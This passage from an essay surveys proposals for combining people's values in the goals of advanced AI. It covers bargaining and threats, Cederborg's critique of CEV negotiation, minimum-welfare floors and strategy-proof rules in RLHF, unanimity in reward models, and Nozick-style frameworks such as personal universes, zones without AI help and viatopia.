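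People gain less from trade when they want the same resources for different purposes. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie may find it easier to make a deal with Claudia than with Bob, although she and Bob seem to have more in common. Mira and Tomas, from the opening example, are in a similar position to Annie and Bob. They have nothing to trade because each values every unit of resources equally and puts no value on the other's ideal.

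If the correct moral view also values resources in this way, its supporters will depend heavily on what they own before trading begins. Forethought guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people whose wants grow in proportion to resources as in the whole population, so if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists would make up about 1% of that group. Few people today have wants on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. The estimate is very rough, and great wealth might give many selfish people such wants too.

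The timing of a bargain also matters. People who mainly want a comfortable life might accept a small share of the universe's resources if they bargained now. Once they are rich, they may have only wants that require more galaxies, so they will ask for a larger share. A majority could also prevent trade by banning something that it doesn't care about but a minority values highly.

Threats can turn bargaining into a source of harm. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would be better if Alice had never existed. People with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and so lose most of what they own to people like Alice, even if nobody carries out a threat.

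Carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the good in the world. Suppose 99% of resources produce 99 units of good and the other 1% goes to carrying out threats. If resources used for threats do 100 times as much harm as the same resources would otherwise do good, they produce 100 units of bad, and the total is −1. Forethought thinks preventing this would be worth large sacrifices, but doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented it, or that such a system would last. If threats could be prevented, Forethought expects trade to produce a mostly-great future on most of the moral views it considers, but not on those where value keeps growing in proportion to resources. It also recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to ideals that are easy to satisfy, because this would take very little from the others.

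### Bargaining with people who wish others harm

In the forum post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg objects to any AI that does what a group wants, including one that carries out CEV. The main example is a version of CEV in which delegates representing everyone's idealised selves negotiate in a parliament. Cederborg argues that such a negotiation rewards people who want to hurt others.

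Suppose Mira and Gregor are dividing the world's resources, and each person's score is the share they get. If they don't agree, a coin toss decides who takes everything. Each expects a score of 0.5 from the toss, so neither will accept less than half, and they divide the resources equally.

Now suppose Gregor also enjoys hurting Mira. If he won the toss, he would take everything and torture her, which would raise his score to 1.1 and lower hers to −10. Mira now expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5 from the toss, and Gregor expects 0.55. If they agree that Mira gets a share *m* and Gregor leaves her alone, the Nash product is (*m* + 4.5) × (0.45 − *m*). It falls as *m* rises from 0, so Gregor gets everything, which is twice the share he would get if he didn't want to hurt Mira.

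A ban on threats wouldn't prevent this, because Gregor's preferences are enough to cause it even if he threatens no one. Outnumbering him may not help much either. If he were one voter in a thousand, his chance of winning a lottery would fall to 0.1%, but a very powerful AI could make the harm correspondingly worse. A harm of −10,000 would still take 10 points from Mira's expected score.

Reflection might remove Gregor's cruelty, as it removed Fred's hatred in Yudkowsky's example. But some people regard punishing others as a duty, and thinking longer might make them more consistent about it. In Cederborg's thought experiment, the negotiation produces a world with places designed to punish individual heretics. Cederborg thinks it is a mistake to assume that what the negotiation defines as good for a group will be good for the people in it.

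One repair is to change the fallback so that the AI does nothing when people disagree. Mira and Gregor then both fall back to 0, the product is *m*(1 − *m*), and they get half each. Gregor gains nothing from his cruelty because he can't act on it without Mira's agreement. But this fallback gives an advantage to people who are content with the present world. If Mira were dying of a disease that only the AI could cure, she would again have to accept almost any offer.

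The AI could also ignore malicious wishes, but then somebody has to define "malicious". Wanting to torture a neighbour clearly counts, but wanting a murderer to go to prison is a less clear case.

Cederborg's own suggestion is to give each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that concern her. Mira could then reject Gregor's wish to hurt her before the bargaining started. This seems the most promising fix, but it also limits kind wishes, such as many that parents have for their children, and makes it harder to satisfy values about what happens everywhere. Tomas, for example, wants nobody to suffer. If Mira can reject that wish as it applies to her, he can't have a world without suffering unless she agrees.

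Designers could keep the original negotiation and rely on a safeguard such as Yudkowsky's Last Judge, who could veto a terrible outcome. Cederborg replies that any safeguard might fail, so designers shouldn't choose a goal that would be disastrous without one. According to *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, building a more limited AI first doesn't remove the danger either, because somebody could still build the more ambitious kind later.

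### Floors and strategy-proof rules for AI systems

Developers who train today's AI systems could limit how badly a model serves any one person. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to calculate the effect of such a limit. They describe each option by a list of features, and each person's values by a weight on every feature. A model's "impact" is how much more or less of each feature its choices deliver, on average, than random choices would. A person's welfare is the sum of her weights, each multiplied by the model's impact on that feature.

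One rule maximises total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor. In the opening example, a floor of 0.2 would lead this rule to choose *s* = 0.8, leaving Effort a fifth of the resources. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor works like giving extra weight to the people it protects. In this example, Tomas's score would count twice. Raising the floor as far as possible gives the maximin result.

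Developers can set some minimum guarantees without comparing one person's gains or losses with another's. To ensure that a model serves everyone at least as well as random choices would, they only need to know whether each person gains or loses. They could also limit each person's loss to a fraction of the most that person could gain.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several rules on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. Among the 2,387 annotators who provided the language model data, maximising total welfare, ordinary RLHF and a rule designed to prevent misreporting all left some worse off than random choices would have. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of this fall came from a small number of people who needed the floor's protection.

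The people who most need minority protection are also the ones whose protection requires the largest sacrifice from everyone else. The researchers calculated these results from fitted preferences rather than by measuring newly trained language models. They also reduced the responses to 15 features, and a floor can't protect a value that those features leave out.

Other researchers have proposed training methods with similar aims. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MaxMin-RLHF, which applies maximin to different types of preference in the population. Kim and colleagues proposed a form of proportional alignment in 2025.

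Any rule that responds to people's stated values may tempt them to misstate those values. Under the sum, Tomas can get all the resources by tripling his scores. Under maximin, he can raise Effort's share to three quarters by dividing his scores by three. Neither change helps him under the Nash rule, but he could claim that his score is (1 − *s*)² instead of 1 − *s*. The product would then be highest at *s* = 1/2, and he would get half the resources instead of a third.

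A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that such a rule in effect offers each person a menu that depends only on what everyone else reports, and picks her favourite item from it. For example, people could vote on each question separately, with the rule counting which side they favour but not how strongly. Another strategy-proof rule, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and does what she wants. It would give Ease a two-thirds chance in the opening example. A single model can match or closely approach the average effects of random dictatorship by giving different answers with suitable probabilities.

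RLHF comes close to random dictatorship when annotators judge consistently, the questions in training resemble those in use, and each annotator has the same influence on every question. It then gives a minority influence in proportion to its share of the annotators. But if most people slightly prefer something that badly harms a few, a randomly chosen person will usually choose it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare loss from random dictatorship has no upper limit in the worst case. The loss was limited in their four datasets because this pattern of preferences did not occur.

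### Written principles

Developers can also ask for judgements based on written principles instead of people's unguided preferences. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had annotators judge responses by their helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It later developed Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide comparisons of responses.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle as a voter. A reward model should then at least respect unanimity by giving a higher reward to a response that does better on every principle. Luise Ge and colleagues had found that simple reward models can fail to do this, and Hollender and Kraiczy explain why using an example with only one voter.

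Suppose responses have two features, and a single voter scores each response as half the first feature plus the second. Response A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.01, 0.01). The voter scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.005, and so slightly prefers C to B. Now suppose the reward model can put only limited weight on the features. The easiest way to fit the voter's comparisons is to put almost all the weight on the first feature, which clearly separates A from the other two. The model then scores C at about −0.01 and ranks it below B, although the voter prefers C. With several voters, disagreement between them can limit the weights in a similar way.

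Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with limits on its size and weights. They also show that simple reward models can respect unanimity if the training comparisons cover all directions evenly and the differences between responses are equally large. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the problem by choosing the comparisons more carefully, though real data won't meet these conditions exactly.

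Requiring unanimity does little to protect a minority. Giving everything to Ease meets the requirement, because no other division is better for all three people. Who writes the principles matters more. If Mira, Ada and Tomas chose three principles by majority vote, Mira and Ada could choose all of them. If each person wrote one, two principles would favour Ease and one would favour Effort. But a model trained to maximise the sum of the three would choose Ease every time, so a fair share in drafting the principles doesn't guarantee Tomas any share of the result.

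## Arrangements that leave people free to pursue different ideals

Mira, Ada and Tomas wouldn't need to agree on one set of principles if each could live under their own. An AI could then build Ease in one place and Effort in another without deciding which is better. Proposals of this kind differ mainly in how far apart they keep people with different ideals.

### Nozick's framework for utopias

The best-known proposal for letting people pursue different ideals is Robert Nozick's "framework for utopias," from the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Under it, anyone may found a community on any plan and try to persuade others to join. Members may leave, and no community may force its way of life on outsiders. The framework requires only a minimal state. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that such a state protects everyone's rights and leaves them free to join whatever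 voluntary associations they like.

Nozick's main argument starts from how different people are. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses, Gandhi, Henry Ford and thirty others, and asks what single society would be best for all of them. Would it be religious? Would life be serene and secure, or full of danger and chances for heroism? The argument runs:

1. Either the best kind of life differs from person to person, or many very different kinds of life tie as best.
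2. These lives are so different that no one kind of community is best for living all of them.
3. So utopia must contain many kinds of community.

The list supports the first premise better than the second. Four of the people on it, Norman Mailer, Ayn Rand, Bobby Fischer and the Lubavitcher Rebbe, lived in New York in the 1950s. People can evidently lead very different lives in one large, free city, though such a city is already a small version of Nozick's framework.

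He also argues that people who share the same values can weigh them differently. Mira preferred Ease and Tomas preferred Effort because they weighed safety and bravery differently. Any single society leaves one of them with less than they could have had, but if both societies exist, each can live in the one they prefer.

Nozick doubts that anybody could design the best society for everyone, even if there were one. He asks readers to imagine cavemen planning the best possible society for all time. He prefers a filter, in which people try out communities and leave or change the ones they don't like. A superintelligent AI might be a much better designer than a caveman, which weakens this argument. The filter also selects for whatever makes communities grow, which may not be what makes them good. If two communities start out the same size, and one doubles every generation while a happier one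 doesn't grow, the first will be 1,024 times as large after ten generations.

### Personal universes

Nozick's communities still have to share a planet. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes giving each person a simulated world, which an AI keeps adjusting to fit that person's idealised values. He suggests this because he thinks it is probably impossible to merge everyone's values without sacrificing someone's interests. The simulation would look and feel as real as the physical world, and users would probably forget they were in one. Mira could be a king, a slave or a villain. People could visit one another's worlds or share one, and "divorce" if they stopped getting along.

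Anyone who would refuse the experience machine has much the same reason to refuse this. But even if everybody accepted, some decisions would still affect them all, such as how a superintelligence in the physical world should divide the computing power. Suppose there are 90 units. Mira and Ada each need 10 for a perfect world and gain nothing from more, while Tomas's world improves with every unit. Equal shares of 30 waste 40 units. Giving Tomas 70 wastes nothing, but it rewards him for wanting a world that uses more computing power.

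Someone would also have to protect the hardware from people who wanted to sabotage other universes. A failure of the underlying system could end all the universes at once, even if, as Yampolskiy says, the failure of an AI running one universe would harm only that universe.

Yampolskiy suggests the simulated inhabitants could be philosophical zombies, beings that behave like people but feel nothing, in which case Mira's villainy would hurt nobody. But if they can feel, they have interests and values too, and a world built around hers may sacrifice theirs. Every universe would then contain the conflict between values that he hoped to avoid.

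### Zones without AI help

A less drastic idea, from Bostrom, is to keep everyone in the physical world but switch off AI help in some places. Scott Alexander takes this further in *Book Review*, imagining farmers who go hungry if the corn fails and people who have an unwelcome discovery erased from their memories. He wonders about an archipelago where people could move between places with different levels of utopia.

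Suppose Mira climbs a mountain in a zone where she knows no AI will save her. She falls into a crevasse and begs for rescue. Alexander suggests that climbers might agree on a safe word beforehand, but he leaves open whether zones without one should be legal. A safe word that always works removes the danger for anyone still able to say it, but without one, climbers could die while begging for rescue.

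Nozick's work supports two answers. As the philosopher Bader points out in *The framework for utopia*, Nozick's theory of rights allows a community to hold someone to a contract to stay. On this view, Mira's agreement binds her in the crevasse. But under his argument for the framework, a community is utopian only while its members want to be there, so her agreement lapsed when she changed her mind.

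One argument for leaving Mira there is that she knew before the climb that she would beg if she fell, so her begging is no surprise. But people may be bad at imagining their own deaths, and only survivors can say afterwards that they were glad of the rule. A mistaken refusal would also be worse than a mistaken rescue, because it would end Mira's life rather than spoil one climb. The case for rescuing her therefore seems stronger, even though a policy of rescue takes something from the 990 climbers who didn't fall.

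A zone could instead leave rescue to other people. If Tomas goes down with a rope, Mira has a chance of survival but no guarantee, and he does something that really matters. However, some climbers will die whom an AI could have saved.

### Viatopia

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) describes "viatopia", an intermediate state that puts society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to high ground for adventurers lost in the wilderness, who know they should climb before they know where to go. Viatopia would have things useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, ways of avoiding war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible and help people reflect and debate so that better arguments win. MacAskill mentions Nozick's framework as one possible version.

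He contrasts this with utopianism, which has a poor record, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. The second approach gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For example, it doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

A commenter, David Mathers, asks why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. The wilderness comparison is an answer for wealth and safety, which help almost everyone. It is less convincing for debate because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, as another commenter, Wei Dai, objects. Wei Dai also doubts that most people have the ability or philosophical training to reflect well on their values, and thinks AI may make things worse.

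Viatopia also requires ranking futures. MacAskill defines it as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. If the best feasible future is worth 1, a society with a 60% chance of a future worth 0.9 and a 40% chance of extinction has an expected value of 0.54 and qualifies, while a society certain to become a common-sense utopia worth 0.3 does not. For people who reject cardinal values, he offers another definition, which requires a very high probability of a near-best future and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. Neither society meets this definition. Applying either definition requires some view about which futures are near-best.

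*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) gives a different reason not to choose an ideal yet. A civilisation that optimises for one conception of human flourishing has decided what it means to be human before fully asking the question. People who work towards a measure may also stop asking what they care about. Schmer-Galunder compares this to eighteenth-century German forestry, in which foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared away everything else. Timber production rose, but the soil deteriorated and the trees became vulnerable to storms and disease. The damage became visible only after several generations.

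The forest is good evidence against optimising for a narrow measure but weaker evidence against optimising in general, because a forester who wanted the most timber over two centuries would have kept the undergrowth. Schmer-Galunder also argues that many values have a right amount and no maximum, but a value function can allow for that by peaking at the right amount, as Mira's did for happiness. Friendship is a harder example, because it stops being friendship if someone pursues it for its usefulness. An AI could give friendship a high score and still destroy it by managing people's friendships to raise the score.

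Like MacAskill, Schmer-Galunder wants people to wait long enough to choose deliberately, but she puts more weight on disagreement itself. MacAskill wants to keep options open mainly to reach a better future. Schmer-Galunder thinks values need to stay open to remain alive, which would be a reason for restraint even if an AI already knew the best answer.

### Children born into a community

Children born into a community don't choose it as its founders did. Nozick acknowledges that some communities may keep members ignorant of the alternatives so that they don't leave. He also thinks that telling unhappy people to leave a community is a weaker answer than telling them not to join, because leaving is hard for someone with friends and roots there. The stronger answer doesn't apply to people born there, who never had the chance not to join.

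According to Bader, a deeper problem is that the argument for the framework depends only on whether people want to stay where they are, not on how they came to want it. A community that brainwashed everybody would therefore count as utopian. Nozick guarded against a similar problem in the thought experiment behind his framework, in which people create worlds by imagining them. He forbade them to imagine inhabitants whose strongest wish was to live there, since those inhabitants might be contented slaves. An AI that raised children to love their community would do what that rule forbids.

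A common rule could require every community to teach its children about other communities and give them the means to leave at eighteen. This would protect the children, but it would overrule parents whose ideal is a life sheltered from the outside world.

In a personal universe, a newborn has no developed values for the AI to serve, and a world that adjusts to her will also shape what she comes to want. If a real person raises her, she no longer has a universe of her own. In a zone without AI help, a farmer can accept the risk of hunger for himself but has no obvious right to impose that risk on his daughter. Viatopia handles the case of children best, because keeping options open is one of its purposes. But teaching every child to question her values would frustrate communities that prize unquestioning faith.

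### Goods that need a shared world

Some people want everyone to be united in love or in some great common task. Nozick's framework lets any group try this among themselves but doesn't guarantee a goal that everybody shares, and he thinks nobody has the right to impose one.

Freedom to leave can also destroy a good that already exists. Suppose, in a case adapted from Bader, that a town devoted to singing has 100 residents and needs all of them to survive. Ninety-nine think it is the best place in the world, but Ada would slightly prefer to live elsewhere. If she leaves, the other 99 lose their ideal, whereas if they could make her stay, only she would go without hers. Bader uses the original case to argue that getting as close as possible to utopia might require compulsion.

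Personal universes could give everyone a copy of the wild Earth, but not the Earth itself. People who want each other's real company would also have to compromise on the world they share. Suppose Mira and Tomas would each score 10 in a world built for them alone. In a shared world, compromise would lower each score to 7, but real company would add 5, for a total of 12 each. They should therefore share, but then they have to agree on how dangerous their world will be. Yampolskiy accepts that a shared world fits each person less well.

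A zone without AI help depends on the outside world, since an AI that prevents nuclear war protects the people in the zone too. In a viatopia, people who want to build cities across a wilderness would have to wait, because building would remove the option of leaving it wild.

### How strangers live

Tomas wants nobody to suffer anywhere. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* distinguishes utopians who want their kind of community to exist, but not necessarily everywhere, from missionaries, who want to persuade everyone to join, and imperialists, who would force them. Nozick's framework allows Tomas to be a missionary but not an imperialist. Nozick says people who live differently don't harm someone merely because their existence makes him very unhappy.

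Bader gives a reason for this that doesn't rely on rights. An arrangement could in principle satisfy everyone's wishes about their own community at once, but not everyone's wishes about other people's communities. If Mira wants to risk her life on a mountain and Tomas wants nobody to do so, one of them must be disappointed.

The rule is consistent, but it sets aside some of people's most serious values. Someone who wants to abolish slavery everywhere also cares about how strangers live. The framework forbids holding slaves who want to leave, but on Bader's reading it allows a community of slaves brainwashed into contentment.

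Yampolskiy says his proposal is better for everyone except agents who want other people's worlds to suit those people less well. This exception includes Tomas if Mira's ideal world contains suffering, although it seems to describe only spiteful people. He might also believe that the inhabitants of her world can feel. With zones, he would have to live with knowing that climbers were dying when an AI could have saved them. In a viatopia, people would hear his arguments, but others would go on suffering while they decided.

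### Danger and being needed

Nozick's framework can easily include communities where people face danger, but making people needed is harder. Suppose Mira is a doctor in a community that bans medical AI. She saves 70 of every 100 patients with a deadly infection, and an AI clinic in the next valley would save them all. As long as her patients are free to go there, they need her only because they choose to stay. If the community stopped them from leaving, they would have no alternative to her, but 30 of every 100 would die. The right to leave therefore limits how indispensable anyone can be, though patients can still want Mira in particular.

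Nozick thought nobody would choose to be a "queen bee", indispensable to a world of inferior companions, because they would gain more from living among equals with different talents. In his thought experiment, communities compete for members, so each person receives roughly what they contribute. If machines did everything better, most people would have nothing practical to contribute. But Nozick also says that someone may gain a great deal just from belonging to a social network, while taking almost nothing from the others, and that benefit could survive.

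In a personal universe, Mira could be brave if she had forgotten that the danger was simulated. But if the people she rescued were zombies who felt nothing, nobody would have needed her. If they could feel, they might need her, but only because an AI had created them and put them in danger for her benefit. Zones preserve danger and usefulness better, as long as rescue isn't guaranteed. A viatopia would keep the risk of catastrophe very low, but people could still climb dangerous mountains. Its citizens might also be needed to decide where society should go, unless AI were better at that too.

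### Whether the common rules are a value function

All these arrangements need rules about who may leave, who pays for the journey, what counts as harm, and who gets which resources. Wanting to leave people alone isn't enough to settle these rules. Bader notes that Nozick's framework is supposed to protect each community's assets, but the argument for it doesn't establish who owns what. The argument doesn't even rule out killing dissatisfied people, because its only test is whether those who exist are content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick later wrote that a society may coercively demand only an "ethics of respect", a set of rights against interference. This ethics would forbid such killing, but it is a moral principle that applies to everybody.

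A critic could therefore argue that these proposals bring back a universal value function under another name:

1. The rules on exit, harm and resources apply to everyone.
2. Different rules would favour different ideals.
3. So anyone who chooses the rules must put some values above others on everyone's behalf.
4. Doing that amounts to adopting a universal value function, though a small one.

The first three steps seem right. Bader quotes Fowler's complaint in *Stability and Utopia* that communities will see the minimal state as "forcing its ideals on them". Bader agrees that every framework does this to people who would prefer a different one.

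The fourth step is doubtful, because a permission doesn't rank the things it permits. A rule that nobody may drag Mira out of Ease doesn't imply that Ease is better than Effort. One could turn the rules into a function that scores a future 1 if nobody breaks them and 0 if somebody does, but it would score a famine in which everyone kept the rules as highly as a paradise. A function that counted violations would also misrepresent the rules, because an AI minimising the count might kidnap one person to prevent two other kidnappings, which someone obeying a rule against kidnapping wouldn't do.

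People can also accept a rule as fair without thinking it produces the best result. The 99 singers may believe the world would be better if Ada stayed and still agree that she is free to go.

Permissions alone, however, don't determine how an AI should use its resources. Suppose 20 families want to leave their communities this year and the AI can move only ten. The rule that anyone may leave doesn't settle which ten go first. A lottery would settle it without ranking anything, but sending the families who would gain most requires comparing how much each would gain. The AI must also decide how much to spend on moving families and how much on schools or defence. A vote could settle that without a ranking too, but somebody has to choose the procedure and decide who may vote.
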